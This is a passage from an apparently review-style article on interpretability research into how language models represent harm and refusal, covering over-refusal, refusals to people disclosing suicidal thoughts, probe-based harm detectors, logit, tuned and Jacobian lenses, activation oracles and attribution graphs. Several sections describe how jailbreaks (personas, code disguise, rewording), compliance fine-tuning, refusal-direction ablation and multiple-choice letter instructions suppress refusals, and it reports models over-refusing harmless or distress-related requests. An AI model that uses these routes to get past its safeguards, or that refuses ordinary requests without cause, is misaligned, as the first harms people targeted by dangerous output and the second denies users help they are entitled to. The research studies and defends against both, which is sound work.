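The relation between the harm and refusal directions changes again once the model starts to reply. Chua and colleagues computed new versions of both directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of replies. At layer 27, the two directions had a similarity of 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. A strong harm reading during one of Qwen's replies will therefore usually come with a strong refusal reading, however the two were related in the prompt.

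### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal is the most obvious application. If a harmless request produces a low harm score at the end of the instruction and a high refusal score at the end of the prompt, the refusal doesn't seem to come from a judgement that the request is harmful.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a different test, which varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary separately. The model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 8% of those in plain language, although a probe for harm gave the alarming ones an average score of only 0.23. Harmful prompts scored 0.98 even with the trigger words removed, and the refusal rate stayed at 100%. Most refusals in this test were therefore responses to harm, and the mistaken ones came from a smaller effect of vocabulary.

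That result also led the researchers to revise an earlier conclusion. They had found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in the deep layers, and had taken it to mean that refusal depends on a separate feature from harm. But their prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, and many were harmless requests that the model refused. These requests exaggerated the separation between the two directions. A low similarity between directions can therefore result from the choice of prompts as much as from how the model is organised.

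Safety training may teach models to associate innocent wording with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples. A request for a tutorial on building a bomb, for example, would become roughly a request for a tutorial on building something. Harmless queries that models refused were closer to these remnants in activation space than harmless queries that they accepted. This suggests that the models learned to refuse the phrasing as well as the harmful content. The association may also differ between kinds of task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found partial support for the hypothesis that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks.

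If models already represent these requests as harmless, training that ties refusal more closely to the harm signal should reduce the errors. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts activated both directions and harmless prompts activated neither. Refusals of safe prompts in XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised the rates to 23.9% and 33.9%, respectively. On a second benchmark, the method halved over-refusal in Qwen but slightly increased it in Llama. These results support the idea that the models had usable information about harm that they weren't using when they refused. They don't establish what caused the original refusals, because the training changed the models and also penalized them for departing from their usual replies to harmless prompts.

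When a model refuses a request despite a low internal harm reading, the refusal may be a mistake without any internal conflict. The low reading may mean only that one push towards refusal is absent, not that anything pushes towards answering.

### Refusals to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Some over-refusals have more serious consequences. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight chat models replied to social media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Disclosing distress is different from asking for help with causing harm, and suicide-prevention guidance recommends acknowledging the distress, staying engaged and connecting the person with support. Most of the models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B did so with 10%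 to 19%.

The researchers built a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. Projections onto this direction still predicted which posts these two models would refuse. In randomly chosen pairs of one refused and one answered post, the refused post had the higher projection 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

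Ablating the direction then cut explicit refusals to below 1% in both models, on samples chosen to include many refused posts. Ablating a random direction had much less effect. So the mechanism that makes these models refuse harmful requests also contributes to their refusals of people in distress. Goel and colleagues caution that this does not show that the models interpret the disclosures as harmful requests. Their direction comes from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harm. The natural next step would be to measure at the end of the instruction.

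The replies after ablation were often worse. A separate model graded them against a list of 29 problems, such as ignoring the person's concerns or giving inaccurate information. On posts from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one problem rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer replies explicitly mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm. This suggests that the refusals had not been suppressing good answers.

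A response protocol written with clinicians worked much better. When the models received it together with labels describing the post, only about 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a flagged problem, and refusals nearly disappeared. The protocol also lowered projections onto the refusal direction, so Goel and colleagues tested whether that explained the improvement. In Phi-4-mini, they kept the protocol but added back the part of the refusal signal it had removed. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but flagged problems rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, so weaker refusal did not explain most of the improvement in quality. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the signal did not bring back the refusals.

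### Harmful requests that models answer

In the opposite mismatch, the model answers despite a high harm score. Zhao and colleagues found this for some plain harmful instructions and some jailbreaks, where the refusal score turned negative while the harm score stayed high.

Other jailbreaks do not produce this mismatch. Chua and colleagues compared three broad types of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless requests. Prompts that reworded the request drove the harm signal below its usual level for harmless requests but activated the refusal direction. The model still answered these reworded requests, so a high projection onto a refusal direction at a late layer evidently does not guarantee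 a refusal.

The harm signal often returned during the reply. It became about as strong as for openly harmful requests when the prompt used a persona or rewording, and moderate when the request was disguised. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. They may be right, but the harmful text the model has already written is part of its input, and the signal might be just as strong if someone else had written that text.

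Fine-tuning is a clearer case because researchers know which behaviour the training changed. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the models' internal belief about harmfulness. Their project page also describes the harm signal as largely unchanged. According to one line of the forum summary, the fine-tuned model views these instructions as "harmless", but this contradicts the published abstract and appears to be a mistake.

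Here training reversed the model's response to a request but left its assessment of the request mostly unchanged. This is an imposed acceptance, the opposite of an imposed refusal. It is less clear how training affected the link between assessment and behaviour. The harm signal may still push towards refusal but be outweighed by a stronger influence, which would be a conflict. Or later layers may have stopped using the signal, in which case there is no conflict.

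Refusal rates cannot show whether a model fails to represent harm or represents it without using that information to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about encoded requests. The encoding might damage the model's representation of harm, or leave it intact but unused. More or better safety data would be the remedy for the first problem, and repairing the link to refusal would be the remedy for the second. The researchers tried to distinguish the two by transferring a probe to the encoded prompts, but withdrew the result because the instrument was faulty.

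The case for conflict is stronger here than in over-refusal, because adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse. When that direction is active and the model still answers, it has a representation that is known to tend to cause refusal. Researchers would still have to show that the representation acts on that particular answer, for example by strengthening it until the model refuses. The training method in *HARC* offers indirect support. After Chua and colleagues tied the harmfulness and refusal signals together, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals lowered the rates to 16% and 26%, so the coupling wasn't needed for much of the improvement.

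### A detector built on the harm signal

A harm signal can be useful whether or not it disagrees with the model's output. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request as safe or unsafe by which cluster its activation falls into. An operator could use it to cut off replies to requests classified as unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. Latent Guard needs no second large model, and it was competitive overall. It did especially well on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse and on jailbreaks that use persuasion. With Qwen2, it classified 75% of the persuasion prompts correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Because the harm signal persists after fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also expect the detector to keep working on models retrained to comply with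 harmful requests.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a later paper, describes a detector with fewer than 5 million parameters that combines probes at multiple layers. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did, and outperformed Llama Guard 3 across seven open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack. This is strong evidence that information about harm is available before the model replies, even when it then complies.

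A harder problem is that the reference examples may not cover every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If a harmfulness direction was built mostly from requests about weapons, a low score on it may mean little for a request about fraud. Claims about over-refusal have the same problem. A request can score low because the model represents it as harmless, or because the reference examples left out that kind of harm.

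## Reading a model's intermediate layers as words

Probes and directions measure only the properties researchers choose to look for. A harmfulness direction gives a single number for a request, which can't show what answer, if any, the model was forming before it refused. A lens scores the whole vocabulary, so it may reveal an answer that nobody thought to build a probe for. It can also show an answer the model was not forming, because an intermediate layer may not represent words in the same form as the last layer.

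### Three lenses

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes an activation *h* from an intermediate layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, *W* is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training, but it assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

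*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to these methods, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, as it processes the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number of legs. In the lower layers examined, the lens gives fragments such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two older families of open models.

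The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Researchers train the matrix *A* and the vector *b* so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Epifantsev and colleagues, who used the method on hazardous questions, trained one lens on open-ended prompts and another on multiple-choice ones. Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it can show that output at a layer where the model hasn't computed it yet.

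The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They calculated how a slight change to an intermediate activation would alter the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. For each layer, they averaged it over 1,000 passages of text similar to pretraining data:

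*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

The averaging keeps the effect an activation usually has and removes most of what is specific to one sentence. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. On the spider prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens shows the animal.

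| Lens | Correction | Where the correction comes from | What a high-ranking word means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Nothing to fit | The model would write it if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned | *Ah* + *b* | Training to match the final predictions | The model will probably write it next, judging by this layer |
| Jacobian | *Jh* | Averaging small effects over many passages | Activations like this tend to make the model write it, now or later |

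Because the tuned lens learns correlations while the Jacobian lens measures effects, their outputs can differ greatly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to think of Mars before reaching the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards and ranked "Mars" lower.

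The Jacobian lens introduces its own error by replacing many nonlinear layers with one matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) compares it with least squares, a standard method of linear fitting. A Jacobian is the best linear approximation near one activation, while least squares finds the best linear approximation across all activations. The two would agree if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. The paper attributes the lens's bias and its failure in early layers to curvature in the later layers and to non-Gaussian activations.

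### A false conflict in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens: "A", which gives an answer, and "I", which opens a refusal. The row of *W* for "A" is (1, 0) and the row for "I" is (0, 1). An intermediate activation is (1, 0), and the later layers swap its two numbers by adding (−1, 1) to the residual stream. Without the rescaling step, the readings are as follows.

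| | Vector that *W* receives | Score of "A" | Score of "I" | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Jacobian lens | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Model's output | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 73% |

Nothing in this model pushes towards "A". Raising the first number of the intermediate activation makes "I" more likely, because the later layers swap the first and second numbers. The logit lens doesn't account for this swap, so it makes the refusal look like a late change from an earlier tendency to answer. The Jacobian of a swap is a matrix that performs the same swap, so the Jacobian lens gives "I" at the intermediate layer. A tuned lens could learn the same matrix.

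The Jacobian lens can make the same mistake if the later layers behave differently in different contexts. Suppose they swap the numbers in chats but not in ordinary text. A Jacobian averaged over ordinary text would then be close to the identity, and the lens would output "A" in a chat where the activation was promoting "I". This could happen in practice, because text that resembles pretraining data presumably contains few chat refusals. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. That might help if refusals happened to fall into their own cluster. Fitting the lens to chat transcripts would be a more direct remedy.

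### Measuring the gap between a layer and the output

The simplest measure is the probability or rank of a chosen word at each layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens to track a word that the prompt told a 28-layer model not to use. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed. Without the instruction, the probability curves for the two groups of prompts were similar, so the instruction seems to cause the fall. The probability of an answer suppressed by a refusal might also rise and then fall.

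Ranks are easy to over-interpret, though. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked the word "sorry" in 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B. The word never ranked first before layer 22 of 28, and it ranked first in all 17 by layer 23. The researchers took these readings at the third token of the reply, when the refusal had already begun, and they warn that the ranks don't show at which layer the model decides to refuse.

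Following two rival words is more informative, especially with matched controls. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used questions about whether a customer was entitled to something. It subtracted the score of "no" from the score of "yes" in the Jacobian lens, averaged over the middle and later layers. Each of 16 scenarios had one record that entitled the customer and a matching one that didn't. Comparing the two under the same deceptive framing would cancel out a general bias towards "yes". The paper also compared readings at the end of the question with readings at the first token of the answer, to see whether the signal dropped as the model replied.

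To compare whole distributions, researchers use the KL divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

*p*(*v*) is the model's final probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the lens's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *D* is zero when the distributions are identical. In the two-token example, it is about 0.46 for the logit lens and 0 for the Jacobian lens. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of lens.

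A large divergence is therefore not a sign of conflict. The Jacobian lens diverges from the final predictions more than even the logit lens does through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they didn't build the lens to predict the output. The tuned lens diverges least at every layer because it is trained to minimise this divergence, and it could hide a real conflict for the same reason.

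Sometimes the middle layers represent something unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The Jacobian lens gave "orange" at a range of layers and the next piece of the copied word in the last few, and the two did not conflict. Telling the model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear in the lens on some trials, although it almost never appeared without any instruction. An answer could therefore appear in the lens during a refusal merely because the prompt forbids that answer.

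The choice of lens and layers can also change the count of suppressed answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B represented but didn't give. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found 25 prompts with a suppressed answer and the logit lens found 21. In the first 35%, they found 14 and 12, respectively. Choosing the lens and layers before seeing the results is safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) fixed its layers in advance by using the range from Gurnee and colleagues. It also added up the probabilities of groups of related words, which makes the result less dependent on any one token.

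### How well the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each requiring the model to use a known but unspoken concept, such as Mars in the earlier example. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best on all six, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two. The tuned lens did worst, recovering almost nothing on two kinds of prompt.

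They also tested whether the model used the directions the lenses found. On questions with an intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the missing concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. In another test, they swapped one concept for another inside the model. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

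A swap test like this can provide evidence that a concept found in a reading causes the model's output, but it often fails. *J-Space* reports that such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. So if swapping out a suspected answer doesn't change the output, that answer may still have been active.

Outside attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens have had very different results. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported a successful one in the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic collected on the paper. His team fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages and reproduced several of the paper's findings. They also found that Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" ranked highly on ambiguous sentences. Steering against those tokens seemed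 to make the model worse at working out the context, though this result is preliminary.

An independent test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) by measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Fitting it to the smaller model with 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. One modified version scored better at 7 layers, but only because it kept predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens.

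These results conflict less than they seem to. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Its worse performance on tokens up to five places ahead in GPT-2 is more worrying, because the lens is supposed to capture later words. But the test didn't cover unspoken intermediate concepts, which are the main reason to use the lens, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens probably works in some large models, and the spider example suggests that it can work at 4 billion parameters too. Still, anyone using it on a small model should first check that it recovers concepts they know to be there.

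### What the lenses miss

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect them. The tuned lens predicts the output better there, but they found that nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant *b*, which is the same for every prompt. A plausible word from a tuned lens at an early layer may therefore have nothing to do with the request.

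All three lenses can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. The lenses also don't show how concepts relate to one another. A list with "dangerous" and "explain" near the top could mean that the model is about to explain why something is dangerous, or equally that one part of the computation is pushing towards an explanation and another towards a refusal.

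The Jacobian lens may miss some processing altogether. Its most active directions account for no more than about 10% of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Removing those directions often leaves performance on routine tasks intact, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might not show a well-practised misbehaviour either. Refusals are among the replies that chat models practise most in training, so the lens might show little trace of how some of them form.

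### Refusals that begin with ordinary words

Refusals are hard to follow with any lens because "I", their usual opening in Llama models, can also begin "I can help with that". Answers have no standard opening. *SDialog* (2025), which documents a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, found that Llama-3 8B's top first token after harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26, compared with 0.95 for "I" after harmful ones. Comparing "I" with "Here" at a middle layer will therefore tend to understate any tendency to answer.

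Summing the probabilities of several refusal tokens, as Arditi and colleagues did, helps only with measuring refusal. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reported that such a sum could be quite low and still differ greatly between toxic and harmless prompts. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) built lists for both refusal and compliance from the replies of the three Llama and Qwen models it studied. It kept tokens that appeared repeatedly near the start of replies and consistently favoured one or the other. Its measure of compliance therefore uses a list of tokens instead of relying on "Here".

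The words to search for also depend on why the model declines. When Qwen3-1.7B lacks information, it nearly always opens with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turned the direction behind these refusals into token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", so a search for "I" or "sorry" would have missed these refusals.

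Reasoning models are also harder to read this way, because their first words open a chain of thought and need not indicate whether the model will comply. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to one such model and found that "Okay" and similar words dominated the last layers, while "I" and "Sorry" dropped in rank. It interprets this as the start of the reasoning overriding safety representations. But "I" and "Sorry" also dropped when the model went on to refuse, so the drop alone can't show that the model was tending toward compliance.

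### When the refusal words disappear

Training can remove refusal words from a lens's output without stopping the model from refusing. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained chat models to begin every reply by working out what the user intended. They trained the open models on 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a description of its hidden purpose and a safe reply, and on 500 harmless prompts.

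Before this training, when the logit lens was applied to Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, "cannot" was common in earlier layers and "I" in later ones. On harmless requests, the most common token was "Here". After the training, the lens produced words such as "first", "the" and "to" for both kinds of request, which typically open a statement of the user's intent.

The model had not become more compliant. The success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, on harmful requests fell from 88% to 19%. Yeo and colleagues also plotted activations from layers 9 to 14 along the directions in which they varied most, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups. The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so some of that separation may reflect differences in style or subject. But together with the continued refusals, the separation suggests that the model still distinguished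 harmful requests from harmless ones and now expressed the distinction later in its reply.

The refusal direction also weakened. Ablating it produced far fewer harmful answers than it did in the original model, although subtracting twice the direction still produced a significant number. A researcher who relied on early refusal words, or on ablating a single direction, could conclude that training had removed the tendency to refuse when it had mostly changed how replies begin.

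### Describing activations in sentences

Activation oracles are not restricted to single tokens. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers run the original model on a text and record one activation for each token at a chosen layer. They insert these activations into the oracle's prompt in place of placeholder tokens and add a question in ordinary language. If the model refused, they might ask what it would otherwise have answered.

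The oracle usually gives a fluent reply even if the activations contain nothing relevant. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces part of the problem to training. Many training questions are about prompt details that are hard to recover from activations, which may reward guessing. An oracle may also learn to reconstruct the original text and answer from that, a shortcut known as text inversion.

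Text inversion is a particular problem for the study of refusals. An oracle that had recovered a question about picking locks could describe the model as willing to help but obliged to refuse, simply because that is a plausible description of a chat model. It could even supply the missing answer itself, since it is a copy of the same model. One useful check would be to give another model only the text and see whether it produces the same description.

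Many descriptions are also too vague to test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation of Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing hallucinations by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove erratic guesses, but a plausible guess that the oracle makes every time would still pass. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a suppressed answer may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

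*Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper that named the method, includes a small test that shows why comparisons with simpler methods matter. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its statements worked about equally well.

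## Refusing and answering as competing computations

A lens reading covers one layer, but a refusal or an answer develops over many. If the two compete, one should interfere with the other at some point in the computation, and intervening there should change the reply. Epifantsev and colleagues looked for such a point by asking Llama-3.1-8B the same hazardous questions in two forms, one that it sometimes refuses and one that it almost always answers.

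### The same questions in two formats

The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions that experts wrote to measure hazardous knowledge. For the open version, the researchers removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them, so that "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". They then grouped the questions by how many of Llama's ten replies to the open version were refusals: none, one to five, or six or more. Qwen3-8B refused about 1% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama, so they split its questions by whether it had ever refused them.

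In the multiple-choice version, a response counted as a refusal if the most probable next token was anything except A, B, C or D. In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it mostly refused in open form as on those it never refused.

The multiple-choice format can also weaken refusal of more blatantly harmful requests. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models on questions where every option was harmful, and some models that had refused the open-ended request picked an option or even justified it.

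However, the answer options alone do not stop Llama from refusing. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt gave the options and explained that exactly one was correct, the probability of the refusal token "I" was still between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and putting it in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference. A model that obeys this instruction cannot refuse, so the "multiple-choice effect" may be mostly due to following format instructions.

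### Where the letter and the refusal appear

The researchers used tuned lenses to follow the correct letter in the multiple-choice prompts and the refusal token in the open ones. They also found the layer where the refusal direction was strongest.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter rises (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token rises (open) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
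| Refusal direction peaks | Layer 11 | Layer 16 |

The answer letter's score rose in the same way whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. In the multiple-choice prompts, the score for the refusal token, "I", stayed near zero at every layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted that lens to prompts where the model nearly always gives a letter, so the lens could have learned to score "I" low regardless of what the activation contained.

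The refusal direction, extracted from a separate safety dataset, provides a check that doesn't depend on the lens. The check is the direction's cosine similarity with Llama's activations at layer 11, measured on the first template token after the user's message.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | About 0.34 |
| Mostly refused questions, open | 0.11–0.12 |
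| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign reference prompts | About 0.03 |

For open questions, the similarity increased with how often Llama refused them. In multiple-choice form, all groups were close to the benign prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen. Its similarities were near zero in both formats, and its groups of refused questions contained only 40 and 27 items. Epifantsev and colleagues treat the Qwen result as suggestive.

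They explain the Llama result by saying that the model reaches a letter quickly, which stops a slower refusal from building up. The order of the layers doesn't fit this very well. The similarity is already low at layer 11, four layers before the letter starts to rise, so the letter would have to block the refusal before the lens can detect the letter. It seems more likely that the instruction changes how the model processes the request early on, and that the refusal barely starts.

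Another control supports the same conclusion. Removing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice activations barely changed the letter probabilities. If a refusal signal had been suppressing the correct letter, removing it should have raised that letter's probability.

### Removing the heads that promote a letter

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers ablated the ten attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the letters A, B, C and D. They measured each head's contribution by converting its output into vocabulary scores, adding up the scores for the four letters, and averaging the sum over questions that the model answered correctly. They ablated the heads while Llama answered other questions, which it mostly refused when they were asked in open form.

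The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers had little effect. The researchers call this direct evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusal.

The effect is small, though. The correct letter was still much more likely than "I", which regained less than a tenth of the roughly 0.5 probability it has without the letter instruction. The ablated heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the lens shows the letter ahead, so they probably reinforce a choice made in earlier layers. In Qwen, the letter was much harder to displace, and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero. Refusal also did not return in Llama when the system prompt demanded a letter.

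Even the small rise in Llama may not involve refusal specifically. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the letters' scores raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the model starts with the probabilities below, and ablation lowers the scores of all four letters by 2.1 and changes nothing else. The starting figures for the wrong letters and the other tokens are invented.

| Token | Before | After |
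|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 77% | 63.4% |
| Three wrong letters | 20% | 16.5% |
| "I" | 0.75% | 5.0% |
| All other tokens | 2.25% | 15.1% |

These figures are close to the published ones, although the score of "I" hasn't changed. The random heads don't rule this out, because nobody selected them for promoting letters. A better test would compare "I" with "The", which opens 31% of Llama's open replies that aren't refusals. If "I" rose much more than "The", the heads would have been suppressing refusal in particular.

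The behavioural result is better supported than the causal one. Llama can often pick out the right answer to a question it refuses, and an instruction about format determines which reply it gives. This shows competition between refusing and answering across different prompts, but not that an answer was active but suppressed while the model was refusing. To show that, researchers would have to find the answer in the activations from the open prompts, which don't call for a letter, and then show that it makes refusal less likely.

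### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt. It can show both features that promote answering and features that promote refusing in the same reply, so it suits this question better than a comparison of formats does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

The method starts by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs with few features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

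For a particular prompt, they then copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. With these changes, each feature's effect on a later one is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune those with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand. With the usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

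The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to match with a sport. The "can't answer" features received input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. They received more input from "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. The arithmetic for Batkin and Michael Jordan might look like this, with invented numbers and a threshold of zero.

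| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an assistant | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar name | +2 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 5 (active) | −1 (inactive) |

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin led the model to name seemingly random sports, such as chess. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to make it refuse.

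The same circuit may explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features, apparently because his name was familiar rather than because the model knew his papers. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused, which was more accurate than its original answer.

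In the Batkin example, a guess and an apology competed within a single prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues did not find such competition. But harmful requests involve partly different features, so we can't assume the default circuit applies to them.

Refusal and compliance can also compete over the course of a reply. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a puzzle whose solution spelled "bomb", together with a request for instructions. The model solved the puzzle and wrote "To make a bomb" before it refused. At that point, features for bomb-making were active at roughly 80% of their level in an openly harmful request, and the next word had about a 5% chance of being "I", followed by a refusal. The model instead finished its sentence and then wrote "However". The researchers think that pressure to stay grammatical and consistent delayed the refusal until the model could start a new sentence. When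 they told the model not to use punctuation, it complied for longer.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph covers only part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute model without prompt-specific corrections, using text where the original, a small 18-layer model, predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's top prediction matched in half the cases. In Haiku, the substitute reproduced the feed-forward outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. The corrections make the substitute match the original on a given prompt, but they appear in the graph as "error nodes" whose origin is unexplained.

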